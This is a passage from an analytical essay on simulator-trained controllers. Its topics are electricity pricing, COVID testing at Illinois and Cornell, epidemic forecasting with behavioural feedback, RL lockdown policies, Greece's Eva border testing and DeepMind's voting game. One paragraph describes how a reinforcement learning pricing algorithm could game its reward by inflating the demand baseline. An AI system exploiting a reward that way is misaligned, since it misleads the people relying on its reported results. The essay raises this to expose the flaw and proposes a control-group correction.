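Frequent or poorly timed events could add to the fatigue. Utilities usually limit critical-peak days to 10 to 15 a year, but they often have to use nearly all of them to collect their planned revenue. Borenstein found that, over three years of a programme run by the Californian utility PG&E, 42% of the days the utility chose were not among that year's 15 highest for forecast demand. A controller with no fixed quota could choose days better, though customers might be put off joining if the number of days were unlimited.

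In a separate experiment, *Show Me the Money! A Field Experiment on Electric Vehicle Charge Timing* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2025) found that payments cut charging in peak hours by 49%, while an appeal to the public good had no detectable effect. Drivers returned to their old charging times after the payments ended, but in Stockholm traffic stayed somewhat lower in the year without a congestion charge. Because the drivers formed no lasting habit, their response depends mostly on the current payment, which makes charging easier to simulate.

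### Prices set by a learning algorithm

Reinforcement learning could in principle find better prices than a fixed schedule. Each daily price schedule takes a workday to test, so a thousand trials in an office would take about four years, and a developer would want to start in a simulator. In OfficeLearn, a simulator built for this purpose by Lucas Spangher and colleagues, the algorithm sets hourly prices for simulated office workers, who respond according to formulas the developers chose. What the algorithm learns therefore depends heavily on those formulas.

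Borenstein uses a common one to estimate how much households would gain or lose overall from new prices:

q = a·p^ε

Here q is a household's use in a given hour, p is the price in that hour, a reflects its usual use, and ε is the *elasticity*, which measures how strongly use responds to price. Borenstein considers −0.1 realistic in the short run and −0.3 possible once more devices respond automatically. With ε = −0.1, a price rise from 16 to 80 cents cuts use by 15%, which is within the range found in the experiments with critical-peak prices.

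The same formula greatly underestimates the response of the cars in Alberta. For a 19% discount, it predicts 2% more use with ε = −0.1 and 6.5% more with ε = −0.3, but charging in the discounted hours rose by 54%. A developer could fix this by choosing a larger elasticity for cars. The harder problem is that the formula treats each hour separately, so a high price at 6 p.m. reduces use at that hour without increasing it at 10 p.m. In Alberta, time-of-use pricing removed about 2.4 kWh per car per day from the peak hours and added about 2.7 kWh to the others. An algorithm trained with the formula would never encounter the new peak that this shift creates, so it would not learn to avoid it.

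Adding a rule that moves demand to cheaper hours would help, but the algorithm could then rely too heavily on small price differences. The California Energy Commission found that customers needed a financial incentive to reduce their use but did not respond strongly to changes in its size. If that holds for office workers, an algorithm that fine-tunes hourly prices would do little better than a simple two-price schedule. A trial on real workers would need to compare the algorithm with such a schedule, since beating a flat price would not show that the learning had helped.

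The algorithm might also learn to inflate the baseline itself. Suppose its reward is the reduction below an office's average use over the previous three days, and the office normally uses 100 kWh each afternoon. The algorithm lowers the price for three days, and use rises to 110 kWh. On the fourth day it raises the price, and use falls to 90 kWh. It is rewarded for a reduction of 20 kWh, although use is only 10 kWh below normal and the office has used 420 kWh over the four days instead of 400. The mistake is in the reward, so this can happen even if the workers are honest and the simulator predicts their behaviour perfectly. A developer could correct the reward by measuring demand against a control group whose prices the algorithm does not set.

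A controller for data-centre cooling faces an easier problem because the equipment it adjusts, such as fans and pumps, responds according to physics. Electricity customers might use more power one day to earn a rebate the next, or leave the programme, but cooling equipment does not respond to incentives. The simulator still needs regular updates because filters clog, the weather changes and the servers' workload varies, and an optimiser can still exploit its errors. Engineers can test a new setting on one cooling unit and expect similar units to respond in much the same way, provided they account for shared equipment. That would change if the data centre began charging its customers more for computing at hot times of day, because they could then move their jobs to the same cheap hour.

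## Virus testing on two university campuses

In the summer of 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was available, the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign planned to bring back some 35,000 undergraduates by testing everyone on campus twice a week and isolating anyone who had the virus. The testing rule was a simple controller that used test results to determine who could enter buildings, who had to isolate and how often each group had to test again. As in Stockholm, people rather than an algorithm chose the rule, after comparing alternatives in a simulator. But disobedience mattered more here, because a driver who evades a congestion charge adds only one car to the traffic, while a student who ignores an isolation order can infect a roomful of people, who can then infect others.

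### A campus of 46,850 simulated people

*Mitigation of SARS-CoV-2 transmission at a large public university* (Ranoa, Holland and colleagues, 2022) describes the agent-based model behind the plan. The model simulated 46,850 individuals with daily schedules based on real class timetables from autumn 2019. Outside class they ate in restaurants, studied in libraries and socialised. On Thursdays and at weekends, 7,000 students went to bars, and every night 5 of the 50 residents in each dormitory went to a party.

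The model measures airborne virus in *quanta*. One quantum is the dose that infects 63% of the people who inhale it. An infected student gives off 4 quanta an hour sitting quietly in class and 150 talking loudly in a bar. The chance of catching the virus in a given place is

P = 1 − exp(−m · I · N)

where N is the person's exposure to quanta there, I is how fast they breathe in air, and m is the reduction from masks. If both people wear masks, m is about one half, and a dose that would have infected 63% of people infects 39%.

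The modellers adjusted one parameter until an unchecked outbreak doubled every 2.5 days, as cases had in Chicago early in the pandemic. They had no comparable data on how students behave under mass testing. In the model, tests missed 11% of infections, results took five hours, and contact tracers found half of an infected person's close contacts. Everyone who tested positive went into isolation and had no further contact with the rest of the campus.

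The model's main output was the *reproduction number*, the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if this number is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. The model's estimate was about 3 with no measures and still above 1 with masks and distancing. Adding two tests a week lowered the estimate to 0.35, and also adding contact tracing and a phone app that warned of exposure lowered it to 0.19.

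A simpler calculation shows why the frequency of testing matters. On the scale that Ranoa and colleagues use, infectiousness is 0.15 on the third day after exposure, 1.0 on the fourth and 0.82 on the fifth, and totals 2.8 over the whole infection. Isolating on day three therefore prevents almost all transmission, but by day five most of it has already happened. Averaged over the possible test days, weekly testing leaves 71% of transmission and twice-weekly testing leaves 45%. Testing twice a week would lower a reproduction number of 3 to about 1.3, still above 1, so the plan also needed the other measures.

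### Two forecasts

The modellers made one forecast for arrivals and another for the semester. *Entry screening and multi-layer mitigation of COVID-19 cases* (Elbanna, Wong and colleagues, 2020) estimated how many students would arrive infected by multiplying the number of students by the share of people in Illinois who were infected. In July this gave 45,000 × 0.44%, or 198 cases, with a 68% range of 108 to 288. A later estimate gave 270. From 12 to 23 August the university found 288 cases. The comparison is inexact, because fewer than 45,000 students came back and the 288 may include staff, but the forecast was about the right size. It also required no assumptions about what students would do on campus.

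The semester forecast did require them. News reports give it as either 500 or 700 cases because Nigel Goldenfeld, a physicist who helped lead the modelling, expected about 500 infections during the semester in addition to the 200 people who arrived infected (Illinois Newsroom, *U Of I Officials*). *Some College Administrators Ignored Campus Coronavirus Models* (Knight, 2020) compares the lower figure with the more than 1,800 cases found between 16 August and 13 September. That count includes arrivals, so 700 is the fairer comparison, but the campus still had two and a half times that many cases within four weeks.

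| | Forecast | Found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On arrival | 198, later 270 | 288 |
| By 13 September | | More than 1,800 |
| By 12 October | | 2,645 |
| By November | 700 by Thanksgiving | More than 3,800 |

In the first week of classes, Goldenfeld still expected 700 cases by Thanksgiving, give or take somewhat more than 100, according to IPM Newsroom's *U Of I Launches COVID-19 Database, Reports More Than 300 Positive Cases*. Elbanna and colleagues ran each simulation ten times and reported the spread of the results. This spread measures how much the results vary by chance if the model's assumptions are right, but it doesn't test those assumptions.

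### The assumption that failed

Ahmed Elbanna, another lead modeller, said that the team fully expected students to go to parties, according to The Daily Illini's *Professors highlight issues with University's COVID-19 predictions* (2020). But the modellers wrongly assumed that students who knew they were infected would stay away. Some attended or hosted parties after testing positive. The modellers also did not expect students to ignore contact tracers' calls, says Rebecca Smith, an epidemiologist on the team, in WOSU's *What The University Of Illinois Learned From Reopening Amid The Pandemic*.

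The Nashville simulator had a similar flaw, since it kept the control system on in every controlled car, while real drivers often switched it off. On campus, even a few people who ignore their test results can keep an outbreak from shrinking. Suppose masks and distancing bring the reproduction number down to 2. Twice-weekly testing then cuts it to 0.89, and the outbreak shrinks. If one infected person in ten ignores a positive result and carries on as normal, testing leaves 50% of transmission instead of 45%, and the reproduction number rises to 1.

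Isolation was also slower than in the model. Results took 11.2 hours on average over the semester, not five, and the health department's contact tracing took longer than the modellers had assumed. Elbanna thought that parties and broken isolation probably did more damage than late results. But Mukherjee, Bose and colleagues built a separate model using data from the Illinois programme. In *Evaluation of reopening strategies for educational institutions during COVID-19* (2021), they found that testing becomes largely ineffective when it takes more than a day to get results and isolate people.

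There was some reason to expect students to isolate. WBEZ, a Chicago radio station, reported that in a July pilot the share of positive tests rose to 1.5% after people socialised, and that repeated testing brought it down to 0.2%. But most undergraduates were not yet back. At the University of Bristol in England, 99% of surveyed students with a recent positive test said they had isolated (*Contacts and behaviours of university students during the COVID-19 pandemic*). They may have overstated their compliance. A review, *Knowledge, Attitudes, and Behavior Related to COVID-19 Testing*, notes that studies comparing what people said with what they did were more likely to find low compliance. One large British survey found compliance lowest among men and younger people.

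The modellers also had warnings about non-compliance. Brent Roberts, who directed the university's centre for social and behavioural science, wrote on 16 August that the university should plan for more rule-breakers than it cared to admit. Elbanna and colleagues themselves warned that non-compliance could be "very destructive". Smith told The Daily Illini that modellers do not like to make up numbers when they have no data. But assuming that everyone isolates also means choosing a number, 100%, which is the most favourable one possible.

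Assuming lower compliance might not have been enough to fix the forecast. Ranoa and colleagues report a simulation in which only 60% of students complied with testing, isolation and quarantine. The reproduction number rose from 0.19 to 0.5, which would still have ended the outbreak quickly. On the real campus, the number went above 1 in four separate periods and was often between 0.75 and 0.85 while cases were falling. Perhaps the students who ignored isolation also socialised most, so each spread the virus more than an average student would have.

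### Two weeks of restrictions

On 2 September the University of Illinois reported that cases were on track to double every week. It warned of up to 8,000 cases by the end of the semester, or roughly 100 a day until Thanksgiving. For two weeks, undergraduates were to leave home only for essentials such as classes, virus tests, work and food. More than 100 students already faced discipline, and the university threatened to immediately suspend party hosts and anyone who refused to isolate. Chancellor Robert Jones warned in *Increased undergraduate enforcement of COVID-19 safety guidelines* that all teaching would move online if cases kept rising.

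A new team contacted people within 30 minutes of a positive result. Undergraduates in buildings with many cases had to test three times a week, while the requirement for staff and graduate students dropped to once a week.

The share of positive tests fell from 2.86% on 30 August to 0.25% on 12 September. The peak came three days before the restrictions, and the University of Illinois said in a later review that the restrictions accelerated a decline that testing and tracing had already begun. Ranoa and colleagues say that they cannot separate the effects of the measures. In October the team reran the model and found that compliance of 50% to 70% matched the case counts, depending on how many infections they assumed came from outside the campus each day. Because the team could adjust both compliance and outside infections, the match is weak evidence for either value.

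Cases rose three more times and fell each time. One rise followed the start of the football season, when students gathered to watch games. After Thanksgiving, undergraduates who returned had to test three times a week, and by 23 December 0.16% of tests were positive.

The stability premise failed in Illinois because the model's rule for what people do after a positive test did not hold once students received real results. The margin premise held up better, because frequent testing revealed the error within days, while the university could still tighten the rules. But an outbreak is only partly reversible, and the mistake harmed the people infected in the meantime.

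### Did the programme work?

The university ran more than a million tests that semester, kept classrooms open and knew of no COVID-19 hospitalisations or deaths among its students and staff. The lack of known hospitalisations and deaths is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most cases were in students, who are usually young enough to escape serious illness.

Ranoa and colleagues also compared Champaign County, where the university is located, with other counties that have large universities, 251 in all, adjusting for age, social vulnerability and state. Between 6 July and 23 December, Champaign had 32.5% fewer cases than expected and less than a quarter of the expected deaths, the largest reduction of any county. The true reduction in infections may be larger, since mass testing finds mild cases that other counties would miss.

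The programme probably does not explain the whole difference in deaths. Nearly a quarter of the period had passed before the undergraduates returned and full-scale testing began. The comparison also does not show whether Champaign already had unusually few deaths before then. *Simulation-based what-if analysis for controlling the spread of Covid-19 in universities* quotes a newspaper analysis from December 2020, which found that deaths had doubled in counties with many college students and risen by 58% elsewhere. If universities caused that entire gap, a campus that spread no infections would reduce its county's new deaths by 42%. Champaign's were 77% below expectation. This check is rough because the two comparisons cover different counties and dates, but it suggests that Champaign had other advantages or was lucky.

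She, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for counterfactual analysis, strategy evaluation, and control of epidemics*, estimate that about 90% of the campus would have caught the virus that autumn if nobody had isolated. They call this a worst case because it assumes that people would have behaved the same way during a huge outbreak, whereas national epidemics suggest that people become more careful. The estimate also assumes that everyone who tested positive isolated at once, an assumption that had failed in August. If they did, isolation cut the reproduction number to 39% of what it would have been, so an observed value of 0.8 implies 2.1 without isolation. If only 60% of them isolated, isolation cut the number to 63%, and the same 0.8 implies 1.3, which means that cases would still have grown without isolation, but far more slowly.

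The test results give more direct evidence that the programme worked. From September on, 73% of people who newly tested positive carried relatively little virus. Most had tested negative shortly before, so testing probably caught them before they became very infectious.

The programme therefore probably prevented many infections, even though the forecast was wrong by a factor of five. Smith defends the model by saying that its purpose was to compare scenarios, not to predict a number. That is a good defence of testing twice a week rather than once, because the ranking of the two does not depend on perfect isolation, but a weaker defence of the decision to reopen, which depended on how large the outbreak would be. University leaders had told the public that they could keep it to 700 cases.

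### Cornell's ranges

Cornell University, in Ithaca, New York, also reopened with frequent testing. Frazier, Cashore and colleagues (2022) describe the model they built for the reopening in *Modeling for COVID-19 college reopening decisions* and compare its predictions with the outcome. The model was *compartmental* rather than agent-based, meaning it tracked how many people in each group were susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered, without following individuals.

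The Cornell team modelled online teaching as the alternative to reopening. Many students had already signed leases in Ithaca, and a survey showed that they planned to come back even if teaching went online. The university would then have had less power to make them test. The team ran both options with 200 sets of plausible inputs, and in almost all of them online teaching led to more infections. An analysis that assumed students would stay at home would probably have favoured online teaching. The result depends on how many students would have skipped their tests. After the semester, the team estimated that more than 80% of those returning would have had to keep testing for online teaching to be as safe as reopening.

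The team also gave each uncertain input a range. In a sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs to see how much the output changes, several inputs could each shift the forecast by more than 500 infections from a baseline of about 250. Frazier and colleagues therefore checked whether testing would control the outbreak across the whole plausible range. Twice-weekly testing kept infections below 1,000 in all but the most pessimistic scenarios. Cornell decided to test as often as it reliably could, and the team modelled rules for shutting the campus if cases passed a threshold. The team also recommended a less sensitive but more comfortable nasal swab, because students might have skipped an unpleasant test.

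Cornell had fewer than 250 cases that autumn, close to the middle scenario in the 2022 paper. Frazier and colleagues call the match accidental, because slightly different inputs would have given a very different number. The middle scenario they published in June 2020 used more cautious values for three inputs and predicted too many infections. The outcome did fall within the range, which is a better test than matching the middle scenario. But in August 2021, with the more contagious Delta variant spreading, Cornell had to strengthen the measures that the model had helped to design.

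In Cornell's model, too, everyone who tested positive went into isolation, so it did not predict the problem at Illinois. The ranges still offered some protection, because a student who ignores a positive result spreads the virus much like one whose infection the test missed, and the team had allowed for the test missing more infections than expected.

Both universities tested undergraduates twice a week for most of the autumn, yet Cornell found the virus in roughly 1% of its students and staff and Illinois in nearly 8%. The difference is weak evidence of which model was better. Cornell had about a third as many undergraduates, and Ithaca, which is hours from any large city, had less of the virus than most of the country. Few Cornell students commuted, and the university could use a hotel on campus for isolation.

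Frazier and colleagues also describe Cornell's students as largely willing to follow the rules, but the available figures do not allow a fair comparison with Illinois. *Booster vaccination protection against SARS-CoV-2 infections in young adults* reports that Cornell students complied with 99.8% of scheduled tests in late 2021. That figure is from a year later and measures whether students took their tests, not whether they isolated after a positive one. The Illinois estimate of 50% to 70% comes from fitting a model to case counts, not from checking how many students stayed in isolation.

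## National epidemic models and border testing in Greece

During an epidemic, many people stay at home when deaths rise, before a government tells them to, and go out again when deaths fall. The Illinois campus model was wrong about what students would do after a positive test. A national model also has to predict what millions of healthy people will do as the death toll changes. *Implicit feedback policies for COVID-19* notes that models developed for earlier epidemics rarely include this response.

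### A contact rate that falls as deaths rise

A standard epidemic model is compartmental, like Cornell's. Its main parameter is the contact rate β, the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if nobody were immune. If an infection lasts D days and a share S of the population can still catch the virus, the reproduction number is β × D × S. The simplest models keep β constant, so the epidemic shrinks only once enough people have had the virus to lower S sufficiently.

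Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, let β depend on deaths. Without a factor they include for the weather, their equation is

β = β₀ / (1 + αf)^γ

Here β₀ is the contact rate in normal times, f is the recent death rate as people perceive it, and α and γ set how strongly people react.

Suppose an invented virus has a reproduction number of 2.5 in normal times. Infections last five days and kill 0.6% of those infected, and the epidemic starts with ten infectious people per million. Here f is deaths per million per day, with α = 0.5 and γ = 1, so two deaths per million per day halve people's contacts. To keep the arithmetic simple, deaths occur at the end of the five days and people react to them immediately.

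| | Contacts stay normal | Contacts fall as deaths rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day of the peak | About 40 | About 60 |
| Share of people infectious at the peak | 23% | 0.24% |
| Deaths per million per day at the peak | 280 | 3 |

With normal contacts, the epidemic ends after infecting 89% of the population. With the reaction, growth stops once the reproduction number reaches 1, which happens at about (2.5 − 1)/0.5 = 3 deaths per million per day. Deaths then decline very slowly, and a year after the start they are still above two per million per day.

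Real people react late because deaths follow infections by weeks. In this example, infections double every 2.3 days at first, so they grow eightfold during a one-week delay before contacts begin to fall. The epidemic overshoots, people become very cautious, deaths drop, and the next wave starts when people relax. Rahmandad and colleagues regard this feedback as the main way a model can reproduce the waves of COVID-19 without outside causes such as holidays.

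The feedback also changes what an order achieves. Suppose the government cuts all contacts by a third. Deaths now level off at 1.3 per million per day instead of 3. People feel safer, so their voluntary contacts rise from 40% of normal to 60%. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so total contacts end up where they were before the order. An analyst who looked only at contacts would conclude that the order had done nothing, although it had cut deaths by more than half.

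### Fear and orders

In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) tried to separate the effect of voluntary caution from that of legal restrictions in the United States. They used mobile phone records of visits to more than 2.25 million businesses to compare places in the same commuting zone that had different rules across a state or county boundary. Customer visits fell by 60 percentage points, and they attribute only 7 of those points to the restrictions.

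The timing supports this reading. Visits began to fall before the orders took effect and closely followed the number of COVID-19 deaths in the county. Customers also moved from busy shops to quieter ones in the same industry, which a general order to stay at home would not explain. Chicago Booth, the authors' business school, reports that activity fell by 8% when governments imposed orders and rose by 5% when they lifted them. An update from the Becker Friedman Institute finds that orders had similarly modest effects later in the pandemic. *Japan's voluntary lockdown* reviews other US studies that support the same conclusion, including one that found no significant difference in new unemployment claims between states that had closed schools and those that had not.

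Comparing counties across a boundary can understate a lockdown's effect if the order also frightens people in the next county, because visits then fall on both sides. The comparison can also overstate the effect, since residents of a closed county can shop across the line. Visits to shops are also a poor measure of activity in factories, as Goolsbee and Syverson acknowledge. König and Winkler (2021), in *COVID-19*, looked at economic growth in 42 countries. Death rates play an important role in some of their regressions, but lockdown strictness matters more in those that follow countries over time.

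Syverson warns against concluding that lockdowns are ineffective. The estimate is of visits rather than infections, and the two can differ widely, as they do in the invented epidemic above. The finding matters for a controller mainly because lifting an order does not bring all the customers back.

### CovidSim and the difference between a scenario and a forecast

In March 2020 a team at Imperial College London used an agent-based model, now called CovidSim, to compare ways of controlling Covid-19. The model places simulated people in households, schools, universities and workplaces across a map of the population. Its results helped shift the British government's policy from letting immunity build up to suppressing the virus.

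One of the team's scenarios modeled what would happen if governments did nothing. Once a government acts, that condition no longer holds, so a low death toll afterward can neither refute nor confirm the scenario. Its credibility has to come from evidence about its parts, such as how fast the virus spreads. The scenario is easy to mistake for a failed forecast, and Rahmandad and colleagues cite the report among early models that "predicted" millions of American deaths. The team did not claim that its settings would match the deaths of the following months.

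Another of its scenarios included a simple controller that closed schools and universities and started social distancing when weekly admissions to intensive care rose above 60, and ended both measures when admissions fell below 15. The original run predicted 8,700 British deaths over 800 days.

Researchers later checked how much this number depends on CovidSim's 940 inputs. With advice from the Imperial team, they narrowed the list to 19, gave each a plausible range and ran the model 3,000 times. The average prediction was almost double the original one, and a few runs produced five or six times as many deaths. The inputs varied by about 20% around their averages, but the predicted deaths varied by 61%. In a second scenario, which tolerated far more patients before closing anything, the deaths varied by 39%. The stricter controller therefore led to fewer deaths, but their number was harder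 to predict relative to its size.

Three inputs accounted for half to two thirds of the variation: the time before an infected person becomes infectious, the delay before cases isolate, and how much distancing reduces contacts. The last two depend on what people do. Neither scenario's range captured the actual course of British deaths, and adjusting the admission thresholds to the data did not fix this. As with the randomised traffic simulator, widening the ranges cannot make up for a reaction that is missing from the model.

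Imperial also published regular forecasts for many countries, which can fairly be compared with outcomes. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* evaluated death forecasts issued in July 2020. Twelve weeks ahead, Imperial's typical error was 98.8%, compared with 23.7% for the best model. Different assumptions about behaviour could explain this gap, but so could many other differences between the models.

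### Forecasts with and without a behavioural response

In a more direct test, Rahmandad and colleagues first collected 490,210 forecasts of weekly US deaths from 61 models, submitted to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in the year to March 2021. Many did worse over several weeks than the naive forecast that deaths would stay at their latest level. The naive forecast does so well because, in the feedback equation, rising deaths push the reproduction number down and falling deaths let it rise again. It therefore keeps returning to 1, where case numbers barely change.

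Only one of the 61 models clearly included this feedback. It assumed that governments would impose measures when deaths passed eight per million per day, and was one of the two best models at long range.

The team then built a deliberately simple model with the feedback equation and ran it for 53 states and territories on 46 dates, using only the data available at each date. In forecasts more than five weeks ahead, it ranked second among all the models. Without the feedback, the same model did worse than most of the others. Since nothing else changed, this is good evidence that including the behavioural response improved the forecasts.

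The test has two weaknesses. Rahmandad and colleagues built their model after the events and admit that hindsight probably helped. Their 46,116 comparisons are also far from independent, since a model that got the autumn 2020 wave right would score well in many states at once.

The Lucas critique still applies if a government uses this model to choose its measures. The fitted values of α and γ combine two reactions to deaths: public caution and government orders. If a controller took over the orders, the part of α that described the old government would no longer apply, and data on past deaths alone are not enough to estimate the size of that part.

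### Lockdown rules learned in a simulator

Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies*, trained a controller to choose a town's restrictions. Their agent-based model, PandemicSimulator, has 1,000 residents who move between homes, offices, schools, shops and a hospital with ten beds for critical patients. At the end of each day the controller receives test results and hospital numbers, then tightens the rules by one stage, relaxes them by one or leaves them unchanged. The stages run from 0, which has no restrictions, to 4, which closes schools, offices and most shops and cuts remaining contacts by 70%.

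The reward for each day is

r = −0.4 · max((n − 10)/10, 0) − 0.1 · (stage/4)^1.5

where n is the number of critically ill people. A small extra penalty discourages frequent changes. A day at stage 4 costs 0.1, and a day with 20 critical patients costs 0.4, as much as four days of full lockdown. Nine critical patients cost nothing, and deaths do not appear in the formula at all. The controller therefore has no reason to suppress the virus any further once the hospital can cope.

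The economic penalty depends only on the stage, so a return to stage 0 in the simulator removes all of it at once. Goolsbee and Syverson found only a modest recovery after real orders ended, so a controller trained on this reward would overvalue reopening. Kompella and colleagues call their scale arbitrary and say officials should replace it with real costs. But no scale based on the stage alone can account for the business that shops lose when frightened customers stay away.

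Each resident has a 99% chance of obeying the rules in any given hour, so on average ten of the 1,000 are breaking them at a time, but they are different people every hour. The simulator has no group that ignores isolation for a whole week, as some Illinois students did, and compliance does not change with deaths or after months of restrictions. Without orders, nobody becomes more careful, and even people who feel ill keep to their routine. In the run without restrictions, the virus infects every resident. Comparing a controller with that run would give it credit for precautions that real people take without being told.

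Kompella and colleagues adjusted one number, the rate at which the virus spreads, until simulated deaths peaked after about 30 days, as deaths had in Sweden. They chose Sweden because its light restrictions made the epidemic there the most "natural". But Swedes changed their behaviour too, and the paper's own version of Swedish rules cuts contacts by 70%. The timing of a peak depends on both how contagious the virus is and how people react to it, so a modeller can't tell the two effects apart from the timing alone. In the invented epidemic above, caution delayed the peak from day 40 to day 60, and a modeller who left caution out would have attributed the delay to a less contagious virus.

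The learned controller beat the best hand-written schedule on every measure across 30 runs and also did well in a simulated town of 10,000. Residents of the larger town are just as obedient, so this result shows that the policy works at another scale but not that it would work with people who behave differently. The schedule was also a weak baseline. It imposed stage 4 after ten infections, waited 30 days and then relaxed one stage every ten days, regardless of how the epidemic developed. Comparing the controller with a hand-written rule that used admission thresholds, like CovidSim's, would have shown how much of the gain came from learning and how much came from responding to hospital admissions.

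The experiment supports the narrower claim that reinforcement learning can find a good policy for this simulator in about four hours on one processor. Officials could use such policies as suggestions to test in models with different assumptions. Kompella and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept and report no use of the controller in a real community.

Later projects change the method more than the kind of evidence. *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning* (2022) learns a set of policies with different trade-offs, so nobody has to fix the weights in advance. Kao, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *A dynamic approach to support outbreak management using reinforcement learning*, trained a controller on a model of Tokyo, Osaka, Okinawa and Hokkaido that includes travel between them. A review, *Reinforcement learning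 for healthcare operations management*, treats controlling an epidemic separately from allocating scarce resources during one. A learned controller for allocating resources did run a national programme in 2020.

### Eva at the Greek border

Greece reopened to tourists in the summer of 2020 with enough tests for about one arrival in six. From 6 August to 30 October, a reinforcement learning system called Eva decided whom to test at 40 ports of entry. *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions* explains how Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues designed it.

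Eva learned from its own test results and needed no simulator of how travellers behave, because each test was a small, quick experiment. In the peak season it made about 5,400 tests a day, the results came back within two days, and a poor choice usually meant one missed infection. A lockdown controller that changed its rules once a week would get 17 trials in a 120-day PandemicSimulator run. Each trial would involve the whole population, and many of the resulting deaths would come after the next decision.

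The system repeated four steps:

1. Every household filled in a form at least 24 hours before arrival, giving its country and region of origin, its destination and the travellers' ages and genders.
2. Eva grouped travellers into types, mostly by country, and estimated the share infected in each type from the past two weeks of tests.
3. Each morning it assigned the day's tests at every port. Most went to the types with the highest estimates, and some went to types about which it knew little.
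4. Laboratories returned the results in 24 to 48 hours, and Eva updated its estimates.

The second step is difficult because only about 0.2% of travellers were infected and some countries sent very few people. If one of 50 travellers from a small country tests positive, the raw rate is 2%, but that may be chance. Eva used a weighted average,

estimate = (K · average + n · observed) / (K + n)

where n is the number of recent tests for the type, "observed" is the share that came back positive, "average" is the typical share across all types, and K sets how much weight that typical share gets. With an invented K of 300 and an average of 0.2%, the small country's estimate is 0.46%. With 5,000 tests and the same raw rate, it would be 1.9%.

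Bastani and colleagues preferred this formula to gradient boosting, a more flexible machine-learning method, partly because officials could understand it. When they added a single positive test from one country to 67,154 real records, gradient boosting cut its estimate for a second country by 81% and raised its estimate for a third by 504%, changes that no epidemiologist could have justified to officials.

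The third step includes exploration, which means using some tests to gather data rather than to catch infections. If Eva had tested only the riskiest types, it would soon have had no recent data on the others and would have missed a new outbreak among them. It therefore ranked each type by a score that rose with both the estimated share infected and the uncertainty of that estimate.

Slow laboratories made this harder. An uncertain type would have kept its high score until results arrived, and might have received thousands of tests before then. To prevent this, Eva updated its records with the expected result as soon as it assigned a test. For a type with an estimate of 0.5%, it added 0.005 of a positive and 0.995 of a negative. This left the estimate unchanged but reduced the uncertainty, so the next test could go to another type.

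### How much Eva gained

In the peak season of August and September, Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have found with the same number of tests. The ratio fell to 1.36 after the peak season, perhaps because fewer people arrived and there was less need to choose whom to test. Ranking countries by published cases, deaths or positive tests would have worked better than random testing, but Eva found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infections as those methods would have in the peak season and 1.09 to 1.14 times as many afterwards.

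These ratios come from a counterfactual analysis, not from a trial that ran both methods side by side. The analysis is possible because Eva's records include tests from both low-risk and high-risk types. For example, if 1,000 travellers arrive from a high-risk country and 9,000 from elsewhere, Eva might give each group 500 tests and find ten infections in the first and one in the second. A thousand random tests would reach about 100 people in the first group and 900 in the second. At the same infection rates, they would find 2 + 1.8 = 3.8 infections, about a third of Eva's 11.

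This calculation needs no theory of behaviour, but it assumes that tested travellers of each type resemble untested ones of the same type, and that the same people would have come to Greece under random testing. The second assumption seems safe for the first summer, because few travellers could have known how Eva selected people for testing.

The ratio of 1.85 is also a poor measure of how many infected travellers were stopped at the border. If Greece tested a sixth of its arrivals, random testing would catch about a sixth of the infected ones and Eva about three in ten, so about seven in ten would still enter the country under Eva. Greece went back into lockdown when the programme ended, but we can't infer from either the ratio or the lockdown how many infections Eva prevented inside the country.

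### How travellers could adapt

A positive test could ruin a holiday, so travellers had some reason to avoid one. Eva created a separate traveller type for a region that differed from the rest of its country, such as Madrid within Spain. A traveller from Madrid who learned of this could name another Spanish region on the form. Eva would partly correct for such lies, because infected travellers from Madrid would raise the estimate for the rest of Spain and lead to more tests of people who said they came from there. A simulator trained on the previous month's forms would have kept predicting those infections among travellers who named Madrid.

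Eva learned from test results, but some of the travellers it selected never turned up for their test. If infected travellers skipped it more often than others, Eva would have underestimated the infection rate for their type and allocated fewer tests to that type, which would have made the error harder to notice.

The government also used Eva's estimates to "grey-list" countries, whose travellers then needed a negative test before entry. According to a press release from Nature Asia, early grey-listing kept out an additional 6.7% of infected travellers in the peak season. After a country is grey-listed, the infected share of its arrivals should fall even if its outbreak continues, because people who test positive stay away. An official who took the lower share as a sign that the country was safe would lift the requirement too early.

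## Simulated people checked against real ones

Unlike Eva, a controller that sets taxes or restrictions cannot learn from thousands of quick, low-risk trials, so its developers have to train it on simulated people. Researchers can check the simulated people against real ones in laboratory games. They train a rule in the simulator, then recruit new players and test whether the rule works on them too.

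### A rule that won votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues ran such a test at the AI company DeepMind (*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, 2022). In each of ten rounds, four players receive coins and decide how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a redistribution rule divides it among the players. In most games one player receives ten coins a round and the other three receive fewer.

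If the rule divides the fund equally, a player who contributes one coin gets only 0.4 coins back, so everyone has a reason to contribute nothing and share in what the others contribute. Suppose the richer player gives 5 of 10 coins and the other three each give all 4 of theirs. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2, and three standard rules divide it as follows.

| Rule | Basis for dividing the fund | Richer player receives | Each other player receives |
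| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of one's own coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richer player gives 5 coins and gets 3.9 back. Over the ten rounds, the poorer real players learned to contribute more but the richer ones did not, which kept the fund small.

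The team searched for a more popular rule in four steps:

1. They collected about 4,000 records of people playing under various rules.
2. They trained neural networks to imitate these people, predicting each player's next contribution from everyone's earlier contributions and payouts. These virtual players also voted, usually for the rule that paid them more relative to the coins they had started with.
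3. They used reinforcement learning to find a rule that would win the virtual players' votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, the strongest of the standard ones in simulation.
4. New groups of people played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, then voted. A rule's share of the four votes set the chance that the group would play its last paid rounds under that rule, so the votes had consequences.

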